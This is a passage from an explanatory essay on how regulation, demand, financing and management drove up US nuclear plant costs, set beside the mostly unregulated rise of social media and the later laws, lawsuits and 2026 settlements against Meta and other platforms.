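Even for the containment building, 30 percent may be too low, because the other categories include some effects of regulation. Companies worked more slowly partly because of NRC-required quality-assurance procedures, and the study counts some of that slowdown as research and development. It also counts thicker walls as research and development. The steel shell of Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor is five times as thick as its predecessor's, mainly because Westinghouse wanted a building that could cool itself without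 pumps. But in 2009 the NRC also required the company to make the building withstand an aircraft strike. Morale is just as hard to classify, because workers get discouraged when they have to redo finished work to satisfy a new rule.

### Before and after Three Mile Island

Another approach is to compare plants finished before and after a sudden change in the rules. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those built worldwide. American reactors under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and later completed, had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Overnight cost excludes interest, so the increase can't be due to financing charges from the delay. The builders must have used more labor and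 materials, and the requirements imposed after the accident are a likely reason.

Costs were already climbing before the accident, which weakens this comparison. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, construction costs rose by 190 percent among the 48 reactors begun after 1967 and finished before the accident, so part of the later increase would probably have happened anyway. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler accept in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016) that the accident raised costs, but argue that the forces behind the industry's decline were present and growing before it.

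Costs also varied widely among plants that faced the same regulator. The second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida was under construction at the time of the accident, but it took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the 2016 paper. The most expensive plants of the period cost more than three times as much.

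The Energy Information Administration tried to separate the causes statistically. It used the year construction began to represent the rules then in force. With other factors held constant, overnight cost rose about 9 percent for each later starting year, which doubles it over eight years. Each 1 percent increase in construction time was associated with a 1.2 percent increase in overnight cost. Average construction time rose from 91 to 132 months, which implies a further factor of about 1.6. Together the two effects multiply costs by a little over three, compared with an actual increase by a factor of almost four.

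Neither the starting date nor the construction time measures the effect of regulation alone. The starting date also reflects everything else that changed over those years, including the industry's own learning, which should have lowered costs and so may hide some of the effect of the rules. A long construction time gives regulators more chances to change the requirements, but it can also result from poor scheduling by managers. The agency concluded that its data could not separate these two causes, and later researchers have not fully separated them either.

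### Who causes an overrun and who gets paid for it

The most recent attempt to divide the blame is a model. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared two hypothetical American plants of 1987. The well-run one cost $1.46 billion overnight and took 72 months, and the typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98. With interest at 4 percent, the gap comes to $1.31 billion. The researchers estimated who caused the gap and who received the money:

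| | Share of overrun caused | Share received as payment |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 30.7% |
| Nuclear regulator | 22.2% | 0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 12.9% |
| Creditors | 0% | 18.2% |

The columns differ because one party's mistake raises another's costs. If a designer sends a factory a faulty drawing, the factory charges for its idle time, the crew on site charges for waiting, and the bank collects interest for longer. A supplier on a fixed-price contract can lose money because of someone else's error, which helps explain why these projects lead to so many lawsuits.

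The regulator's 22.2 percent share follows from the model's assumption that the NRC is responsible for all the rework caused by starting with an unfinished design. That amount is whatever rework remains after the researchers have chosen ratings for the skill of the engineers and builders. Lowering the builders' rating from medium-high to medium raises their share from 26 to 38 percent, and most of the increase comes out of the regulator's share. The comparison between the well-run plant and the typical one also leaves out whatever the rules added to both, because both had the same regulator.

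### Other reasons utilities stopped building

The nuclear boom would have shrunk even if reactors had stayed cheap, because growth in electricity demand slowed and utilities order plants many years before they need them. US electricity use grew by 7.1 percent a year between 1960 and 1972, fast enough to double in about a decade. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by 2.6 percent a year, which adds less than 30 percent in a decade. A utility that had ordered enough plants to double its output now needed fewer than a third of them. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, average spare capacity above peak demand rose from about 21 percent in 1973 to 33 percent in 1982, even though utilities canceled many plants. They canceled coal plants as well as nuclear ones, though fewer than half as many.

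Utilities were also running short of money. At the start of the 1970s, almost 80 percent of them had one of the two highest bond ratings, but by the early 1980s fewer than a quarter did. In 1981 their shares sold for an average of 70 percent of the book value of the assets behind them, so a company that issued shares to pay for a reactor reduced the value of its existing shareholders' stake.

High interest rates made slow projects much more expensive. At 10 percent interest, a plant requiring $1 billion of labor and materials, spent evenly over construction, would accumulate about $350 million in interest over six years and about $870 million over twelve. Koomey and colleagues criticize overnight cost for leaving out interest. Interest only partly explains the timing of the decline, because high inflation kept the real interest rate on reactor loans below zero for much of the 1970s. Expensive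 borrowing mainly hurt plants begun in the mid-1970s and finished in the 1980s.

Poor site management is the best-documented cause of high costs other than regulation. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction built plants for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside manager. They also improved with experience, while outside managers did not. Some of this gap may exist because only capable utilities managed their own construction. But a 1980 survey of craft workers also suggests that poor management raised costs. The workers lost 11 hours a week because materials and tools were unavailable, 8 hours to crowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 hours to redoing work. Changing rules caused some of the rework and disrupted some deliveries, but managers were usually to blame for missing tools.

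Utilities also had little reason to control costs. State commissions generally set electricity prices high enough for a utility to recover its spending and earn a return on its investment. Contractors often worked for their costs plus a fee, partly because nobody could agree on a fixed price while the requirements kept changing. These arrangements can't explain the rise in costs by themselves, because utilities had the same kind of price regulation in the 1960s, when plants were cheap. But they help explain why so few of the people who could have stopped the rise tried to.

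The cancellations also began too early for Three Mile Island to be the main cause. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of them came before the accident, and utilities eventually canceled or indefinitely postponed every reactor they had ordered since 1975. Regulation could still have contributed, because it had been tightening since the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971.

Coal plants provide a rough check on all of these causes. Between plants completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, the inflation-adjusted cost of coal plants roughly tripled, while that of nuclear plants rose more than fivefold. Anything that made all large power plants harder to build would have affected both. The cost of nuclear plants relative to coal plants still rose by at least two-thirds, and nuclear safety rules are the leading candidate to explain that rise. The comparison could understate the effect of those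 rules, because coal plants faced new pollution rules of their own in those years, or overstate it, because reactors also grew more complex for reasons other than regulation.

### France, South Korea and the argument over standardization

If strict safety rules were enough to ruin a nuclear industry, they should have done so everywhere. Institute for Progress points out that every nuclear country has adopted ALARA, and so has the US Navy, which has often kept the cost of its nuclear submarines under control. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, compares overnight costs per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, mostly with the data that Lovering and colleagues collected:

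| | Earlier plants | Later plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s | Up to nearly $11,000 after Three Mile Island |
| Japan | $1,300–$2,400 for most plants begun by the late 1970s | $2,200–$5,700 for plants begun from the 1980s to 2004 |
| South Korea | About $3,500, begun 1972 | $1,690, begun 1997; $1,762–$2,061, begun 2008–2013 |
| China | About $5,180, begun 1987 | About $1,300 for the most recent |

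France falls between the extremes. Its state utility, EDF, built a series of 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts each. Each usually took 65 to 90 months to build, and costs rose only modestly within the series. Costs jumped more when EDF moved to bigger and more complicated designs. While a series was under construction, EDF saved its engineers' ideas for improvements for the next one.

The cost data for the best performers are weak. Koomey and colleagues object that the French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering and startup costs. Adding these would raise the overnight total from €73 billion to €83 billion, or 14 percent, far too little to close the gap with the United States. South Korea's figures are more doubtful, because they come from the utility that builds the reactors and no outsider has audited them. In 2012 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates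 for parts, so some Korean savings may have come from skipped testing. Other evidence partly supports the Korean record. A Korean company built four reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates about 25 percent over budget, and the fourth cost half as much as the first. The MIT Climate Portal also reports that China, South Korea, India and Russia consistently build plants for under $3,000 per kilowatt.

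Low wages help to explain why plants are cheap in some of these countries, but not why Korean plants got cheaper while Korean wages rose. But South Korea was the only one of the seven countries in the 2016 data where costs clearly fell in the modern era, as Koomey and colleagues point out. Some increase in costs seems to have been normal as reactors grew larger and more complex, though the increase in the United States was unusually large.

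In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Ted Nordhaus, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, disputes the view of many nuclear power supporters that America's mistake was to build too many different kinds of plant. He says two companies, Westinghouse and General Electric, supplied the vast majority of American reactors and kept refining two basic designs. South Korea, by contrast, built nine imported reactors of three designs before settling on its own, and those nine cost about as much as many of the standardized reactors that followed. Costs also rose in Britain and France, even though both countries standardized.

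Nordhaus sees two jumps in American plant costs, each after a major change in the rules. Plants finished under the requirements that followed Calvert Cliffs took over two years longer to build than earlier ones and cost about 25 percent more. The second jump followed Three Mile Island. He adds that most of the cost of regulation is in the plants rather than the paperwork. The EPR, France's latest reactor, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. Building many copies would not make it as cheap as the old French plants.

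The best reply is that American plants with the same reactor still differed, because utilities hired different firms to design the buildings, pipes and controls around it. Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that plants of the same nominal design were not identical. The United States therefore never really tried what France did, and its rising costs do not show that standardization fails. Eash-Gates and colleagues also cite a statistical study by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, which found that standardization lowered costs in both countries. The two jumps coincided with other shocks. The first came as inflation took off in the early 1970s, and a 25 percent step is small beside the near-tripling before 1979.

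The two explanations, changing regulation and the lack of standard designs, also depend on each other. Nordhaus is right that American standardization would have achieved little without stable rules, because a company can't build identical plants if the regulator changes the requirements between one and the next. But stable rules would also have saved less money in an industry that kept designing new plants, because a regulator can't settle the requirements once if every plant is different.

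The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia suggest how much can go wrong without a wave of new rules during construction. Their owners had a combined license, which settled most design questions in advance but made changes on site harder to approve. The reactors cost about $35 billion, or $10,800 per kilowatt in 2023 dollars without interest. According to Pielke, the Department of Energy blamed unfinished engineering, late deliveries, components that failed inspection and a workforce that had not built a reactor for 30 years. The second reactor cost less than the first. Regulation may still have contributed indirectly to these problems, if it helped cause the 30-year gap.

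### What the missing plants would have saved

Not building a nuclear plant does the most harm when people burn coal instead. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009, along with 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. To estimate the deaths, they multiplied nuclear output by the deaths per unit of electricity from fossil fuels. They assumed that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, would have replaced all nuclear power. That assumption is reasonable for much of the world in the 1970s and 1980s, but it ignores the possibility that people would have used less electricity or built more dams.

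Peter Lang's *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017) extends reasoning like Kharecha and Hansen's from existing plants to plants that were never built. Lang calculated that if the early trends in cost and construction had continued until 2015, the extra reactors would have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. This estimate assumes that costs would have fallen to about a tenth of their present level. The early decline in costs is a poor basis for that assumption, because it came partly from tiny demonstration reactors and partly from plants that manufacturers sold at a fixed price, often at a loss.

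*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) estimates that the slowdown in reactor construction caused by the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. The American figure is hard to accept, because US utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before the disaster.

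A narrower estimate covers only the 110 gigawatts of reactors that American utilities canceled. Running at 70 percent of capacity, those reactors would have produced about 675 terawatt-hours a year. Kharecha and Hansen assumed about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power, while the estimate cited earlier, of 13,200 deaths from US coal plants in 2010, is equivalent to about 7 per terawatt-hour. If the reactors had replaced only coal, they would have prevented roughly 5,000 to 20,000 deaths a year.

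Most of the canceled plants, however, would not have been needed or would have failed for other reasons. If looser and steadier rules would have saved a fifth to a half of them, losing those plants caused about 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, plus roughly 135 to 340 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The harm would have been largest in the 1980s and 1990s, then shrunk as coal plants installed better filters and natural gas replaced many of them.

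### What the rules may have bought

The earliest American plants had dangerous gaps in their design. Engineers didn't consider earthquakes until a utility proposed to build at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault, or tornadoes until a company applied to build where they were common. Regulators also thought a meltdown was extremely unlikely, but one occurred after only about 500 reactor-years (the combined operating years of all commercial reactors). American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, whereas the earlier rate would have produced about eight.

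One accident is too little evidence for a reliable estimate of the accident rate, and the rules were not the only cause of any improvement in safety. After 1979 the industry also founded its own inspection and training body, because every utility had learned that one careless operator could ruin the others. Still, if the rules cut the chance of a meltdown from 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year to 1 in 10,000, they would prevent about one meltdown every 11 years across 100 reactors.

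Under the linear no-threshold model, a release of 5 million person-rem, far worse than Three Mile Island's, would eventually cause 2,500 deaths. If every prevented meltdown had been that bad, the rules would have saved about 225 lives a year, well below even the low estimate of how many the missing plants would have saved. The rules therefore probably caused more deaths than they prevented, provided that they stopped at least a fifth of the canceled plants.

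The comparison is closer in monetary terms. The 2011 Fukushima accident forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, and the Japanese government has estimated its cost at around $200 billion. Preventing one such accident every 11 years would be worth about $18 billion a year. Most meltdowns would cost much less, as Three Mile Island did, because the containment building would hold. But another serious accident might also have led the public to demand that existing plants close, as later happened in Germany and Japan.

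These averages also mix good rules with bad ones. Separating the cables of backup systems after the Browns Ferry fire and training operators to recognize a small leak addressed failures that had happened, and were probably worth the cost. Weeks of paperwork over a pipe a few inches out of place are much harder to defend.

### A range for regulation's share

Safety and environmental rules probably caused between 30 and 70 percent of the rise in US nuclear construction costs from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. This range is a judgment, since no study has measured the share for whole plants. The low end is close to the share that Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute to direct interference in one building. It also fits a figure cited by the Institute for Progress, which is that changes required after Three Mile Island added only about 10 percent to a new plant's labor costs and 15 percent to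 its material costs. The high end assumes that regulation caused most of the cost increase that the Energy Information Administration linked to later starting dates and longer construction. Some estimates are higher. A 1980 study, also cited by the Institute for Progress, attributed to regulation a 176 percent increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, which would be nearly all of the increase in that period.

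Regulation explains a smaller share of the decline in building, perhaps a fifth to a half. Utilities would have canceled many reactors once electricity demand slowed, whatever the reactors cost. But high costs explain why utilities later chose coal when they needed new plants.

Better statistics on the old plants would narrow these ranges only a little. The number of rules grew steadily in the same years that reactors became larger, inflation rose and the industry took on more work than it could manage. No group of otherwise similar American plants was exempt from the new rules, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest. The causes also amplified one another. A rule that added little cost at a well-run site with finished drawings could add far more at a badly run one, and there is no single correct way to divide that extra cost between regulation and management.

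## How social media grew without rules of its own

Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook from a Harvard dormitory in February 2004 without asking permission, because no agency had the job of approving social networks. MySpace, a slightly older rival, reached a million monthly users at about that time.

Facebook grew from about 1 million users at the end of 2004 to 1 billion in October 2012. That is about ten doublings, or one every nine and a half months. At that rate, Facebook grew about sixfold in the two years a bill has to get through a single Congress.

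| Year | Monthly users | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | No large social networks | Congress passes Section 230 |
| 1998 | No large social networks | Congress passes a children's privacy law, COPPA |
| 2004 | MySpace: about 1 million | Nothing new |
| 2006 | Facebook: 12 million | The House passes a bill to block social networks in schools and libraries, but the Senate does not |
| 2008 | Facebook: 145 million | MySpace and Facebook make safety promises to 49 state attorneys general |
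| 2012 | Facebook: 1 billion | The Federal Trade Commission completes a privacy order against Facebook |
| 2018 | Facebook: 2.3 billion | The EU's general privacy law takes effect |
| 2022 | Facebook: almost 3 billion | The EU adopts the Digital Services Act |
| 2023 | Facebook: over 3 billion | Britain passes the Online Safety Act |

American lawmakers worried mainly about adults who used the new sites to find children. A task force formed after the states' agreement with MySpace reported that bullying by other young people was a more common danger, and that no age-checking technology would solve the problem. Facebook did not add its "like" button until 2009. A law passed in 2006 would probably have missed most of what people now complain about. This illustrates the information half of the Collingridge dilemma.

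### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, because two court rulings had put online services that tried to keep their message boards clean at greater legal risk than those that did nothing. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, an online service that did not review what it carried, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it knew nothing about. In 1995 another court held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for a defamatory post because it removed offensive messages and so acted like a publisher.

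Section 230 removed that penalty. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts, and a service is not liable for removing material in good faith. Suppose a Facebook user falsely writes that a dentist steals from patients. The dentist can sue the user but not Facebook, even if Facebook ignored a complaint about the post. A federal appeals court ruled this way in 1997 in a case against America Online, and other courts followed.

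The protection does not cover federal crimes, copyright claims, a company's own statements or, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. It also does not stop Congress from regulating platforms.

But courts applied Section 230 broadly, even in cases about child safety. A 13-year-old in Texas joined MySpace by saying she was 18. A 19-year-old man contacted her through the site and, according to her family's lawsuit, sexually assaulted her when they met. The family argued that MySpace should have checked ages. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2008, reasoning that the claim was really about messages users had exchanged.

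Social media companies therefore faced neither advance approval nor most of the liability that usually takes its place.

### How 13 became the age limit

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires a website to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to sites aimed at children and to any other site with "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13.

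Getting consent from parents is expensive, so most social networks banned children under 13 and asked new users for a date of birth. A child could get in by entering an earlier birth year. The company then had no actual knowledge of the child's age, and checking further could only have created a legal duty. In a 2011 study by danah boyd and colleagues, more than half of the surveyed American parents of 12-year-olds said their child was on Facebook. Most of those parents had helped to open the account.

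Congress set the age of 13 in COPPA to protect children's privacy, not because it judged social media safe at that age. Thirteen became the working age limit for social media in general because no other federal rule set one. A 13-year-old legally counted as an adult for data collection and got no special protection in the design of platforms.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sometimes had evidence that a company knew children were using its service despite denying it. In 2019 YouTube paid $170 million after the agency and New York State accused it of telling toy makers how popular it was with children while assuring an advertising company that it had no users under 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) can also hinder better age checks. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that because of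 COPPA, a court cannot order Meta, Facebook's parent company, to collect personal data from children, even to verify their age.

### Why change became expensive

A social network becomes more useful as more of a person's friends join it, which economists call a network effect. This makes it hard for any one person to leave. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured the effect in a 2023 experiment with American college students. The average student wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if everyone else stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for all the students, including themselves, to be off it. Many people were therefore using a product they wished did not exist, and a competitor with a gentler design could not easily win them over.

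As advertising revenue grew, it became more expensive for social media companies to change their products. Facebook is free to use and earns more when people look at more ads, so almost any measure that reduces the time people spend on it also reduces its income. The company's revenue was less than $1 billion in 2009. By 2025 it was $201 billion, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in 2026 that if people step away from the product, "they are not going to make any money." Limiting teenagers' time on the site would have cost almost nothing in 2006, when Facebook had little advertising revenue.

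A company that changes alone may also lose users to its rivals. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge refused to restrict autoplay and endless scrolling on Meta's platforms, considering it unfair to single out Meta when its competitors use the same features.

Mergers become entrenched in the same way. The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees, and let it proceed. In 2020 the agency sued to undo the deal, but a judge ruled against the FTC in November 2025, partly because TikTok had changed the market in the meantime.

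### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The FTC was the closest thing to an American regulator of social media, but its main power was to punish companies for deceiving people. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, for example by making public some information users had marked private. The resulting order, finalized in 2012, required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to undergo outside audits for 20 years. The FTC didn't fine Facebook, because it generally can't impose a fine for a first offense of this kind.

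In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. The FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about a month of its revenue. Two of the five commissioners objected that the settlement left intact the business of collecting data and selling targeted ads. In 2023 the agency proposed to bar Meta from profiting from data on users under 18, and Meta challenged the proposal in court.

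The FTC could have tried to write general rules, but Congress had made that hard. In 1978 the agency proposed restricting television advertising aimed at young children. Newspapers mocked it as a national nanny, and in 1980 Congress curbed its power to make rules about children's advertising. The remaining procedure for writing consumer protection rules is so slow that the agency has seldom used it. The backlash therefore left the FTC weaker when social media arrived.

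### Data that companies could withdraw

A nuclear regulator can send inspectors into a plant, but outside researchers who wanted to know what a platform did to its users depended on the platform for data, and the company could withdraw access. Facebook sharply cut outside access in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads from volunteers' browsers. In August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts were spreading. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and its new prices were beyond most university budgets.

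The companies had a serious privacy argument for limiting outsiders' access to their data. The data that reached Cambridge Analytica had come through an academic researcher, and regulators had punished Facebook for sharing too much. But a company can protect privacy and still allow outside research, for example by letting approved researchers analyze data on its own secure computers. Without a legal duty to allow such research, the companies largely decided which questions anyone could answer. Their own staff could run experiments on millions of users, and outsiders learned of the results mostly through leaks.

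### Free speech, lobbying and failed bills

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what lawmakers can require of any company that carries speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm. A state that wanted to restrict social media would probably need similar proof, but the companies held much of the data. Courts blocked several state laws on social media and children in the 2020s. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show are often protected speech. In 2025 it gave lawmakers more room in one area by upholding a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages.

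Facebook spent only about $350,000 on federal lobbying in 2010, when it already had 600 million users, compared with more than $24 million in 2024. Lobbying therefore can't explain why there was no law in the years of fastest growth, although it may have helped defeat later bills. The company clearly has access to lawmakers. On March 26, 2026, the day after a Los Angeles jury ruled against Meta, Zuckerberg had a meeting in the office of the Senate majority leader, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

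Several bills came close to passing. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy law that would have banned targeted ads to anyone under 17. It never reached the floor, largely because Californians objected that it would override their state's privacy law. The Kids Online Safety Act, first introduced that year, would have given platforms a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but House leaders, who said they were concerned about free speech, did not hold a vote.

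The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, in June 2026. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who co-wrote the Senate bill, had already called the House's revised version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). The two chambers disagree about the duty of care. Outside Congress, McKinney, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, called the bill an attempt to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging (*The House Passed The KIDS Act*, 2026). A Senate committee approved a competing bill in August (Campbell, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*, 2026). As of October, lawmakers had still not agreed, though some hoped for a compromise after the midterm elections (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026).

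Congress has passed narrower laws. It removed some protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking in 2018, ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's US business or face a ban in 2024, and required platforms to take down intimate images posted without consent in 2025. None of these laws regulates how a platform keeps people's attention.

### Europe and Britain

Europe has no First Amendment or Section 230. Since 2000, European law has protected websites from liability for users' posts only if they remove illegal material once they know about it. Yet the EU did not adopt a comprehensive law for platforms until 2022, so American law and politics cannot fully explain the delay in regulating social media. The platforms' rapid growth and uncertainty about the harms must have mattered too.

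The Digital Services Act requires every platform to let users report illegal content and to explain its decisions when it removes a post. It also bans ads that target minors using their personal data. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have the strictest duties. They must assess the risks they create, including risks to children and elections, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue.

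Enforcement has been slow, but it has changed some products. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded European users for watching videos, less than four months after the Commission opened a case. The Commission imposed the first fine in December 2025, ordering X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. In February 2026, when TikTok already had well over 100 million users in the EU, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the app's endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications broke the law because the company had not properly dealt with the risk of addiction.

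Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from material such as pornography and posts that encourage suicide or eating disorders, in some cases by using age checks that are hard to evade. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The government published its plan in 2019, Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the duties to protect children took effect in July 2025.

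Ofcom began enforcing the Online Safety Act against pornography sites and small services. Its largest fine by the end of 2025 was £1 million, against a pornography company. Many pornography sites introduced age checks, the clearest result of the law's early enforcement. Several hobby forums announced that they would close because their volunteers could not handle the required risk assessments. Paperwork that Meta can easily absorb can force a cycling forum to close, so a law aimed at large platforms can protect them from small competitors.

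### How lawsuits got around Section 230

While Congress argued, lawyers found a different kind of claim, one about an app's own features. Snapchat once had a filter that showed how fast a user was moving. After three young men died in a car crash at over 100 miles an hour, their parents sued Snap, the app's owner, arguing that the filter encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the case proceed because the claim concerned a feature Snap had built and did not depend on anything a user had posted.

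Lawyers made the same argument on a much larger scale in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers argued that endless scrolling, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters were product defects, and that Meta and Google had failed to warn her of them. On March 25, 2026, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

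The two sides disputed the cause of Kaley's illness. The companies pointed to medical records that described abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. The jurors had to decide only whether the platforms had been a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems, not whether they had caused all of them. Their verdict concerns one person and doesn't establish how social media affects young people in general.

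New Mexico avoided Section 230 in another way, by accusing Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. A company is responsible for its own statements. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. In August a judge added $567 million and said the psychological harm to children was like pollution from a factory. He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

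Courts have not settled how far the distinction between design and content goes. The companies can argue that any injury comes from what other people posted, because endless scrolling would harm nobody if there were no posts to see. Plaintiffs answer that the same posts would do less harm without features that keep a child looking at them at 2 a.m. In June, the trial judge in Los Angeles refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported. If higher courts decide that these features are part of publishing, many similar lawsuits will fail.

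### The settlements of 2026

After the two verdicts, most defendants chose to settle. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Florida teenager dropped a case against Meta in July, just before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection. Meta settled on October 30, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported Snap's settlements the following Monday. By early December, Kaley's was still the only Los Angeles test case to have reached a verdict. About 2,000 related lawsuits were pending when that verdict was reached.

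The largest case began with a lawsuit that 29 states filed in 2023. On August 26, 2026, eight days into the trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make to Facebook and Instagram for users under 18:

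- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, unless the default is changed
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- an optional feed that does not use personal data to choose posts

Meta must also improve its age checks and give an independent auditor broad access to its information. These terms, set by a contract with one company, go further than anything Congress has passed.

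The settlement tries to address competition from platforms it does not cover. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the nighttime block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the amount Meta finally pays also depends on what its competitors do. A statute could have set the same limit for all platforms at once.

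These sums are less daunting when compared with Meta's revenue. The $17 billion is about a month of its 2025 revenue, and the company has ten years to pay it. The 2019 penalty was also about a month of revenue at the time. Meta's share of the Los Angeles verdict, $4.2 million, is about 11 minutes of revenue. But if all 2,000 pending cases ended with similar awards, the total would be $12 billion. The number of possible plaintiffs gives companies a stronger reason to change their products than any single verdict does.

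Liability came 22 years after Facebook's launch. It can compensate some people and improve the product for the next group of teenagers, but those who grew up in between got no benefit from it. It also makes the design of apps depend on which cases reach a court. Teenagers in New Mexico may end up with one time limit under a judge's order, while those in other states have a different one under a settlement.

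### The case for the hands-off years

The best defense of the hands-off period is what people did with the freedom. Section 230 protects not only Facebook but also Wikipedia, restaurant reviews, support groups for rare diseases and the comments under local news stories. If sites had had to defend every user's statement in court, many would have removed anything that drew a complaint. Powerful people complain most effectively, so sites would often have removed posts by their critics. Protesters used Facebook and Twitter to organize during the Arab uprisings of 2011, and women used them in 2017 to name men who had harassed them. Sites that feared lawsuits might have deleted many of those accusations.

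Users also valued the services highly. In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered Americans money to stop using Facebook for a month and found that the median user wanted about $48. The experiment with college students suggests that part of that value exists only because everyone else uses the platform, so adding up such figures overstates what society would lose without it. Still, the benefits were large, and a licensing office in 2004 would have had no good way to foresee them.

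The 2018 sex trafficking law shows how restrictions can go wrong. Craigslist closed its personal ads rather than risk liability, and sex workers said they had lost safer ways to find and screen clients. The GAO reported in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once.

This defense is strongest for speech and for the early years. It does not explain why a company with a billion users could accept a child's typed birthday as proof of age, or close its data to researchers whenever it liked. Lawmakers could have changed either practice without making platforms liable for users' posts. Europe gave websites less legal protection than the United States did, and Europeans still got Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia. But Europe built few large platforms, and American legal protection may be one reason the founders of these companies were mostly in California.

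## What was known about social media's harms, and when

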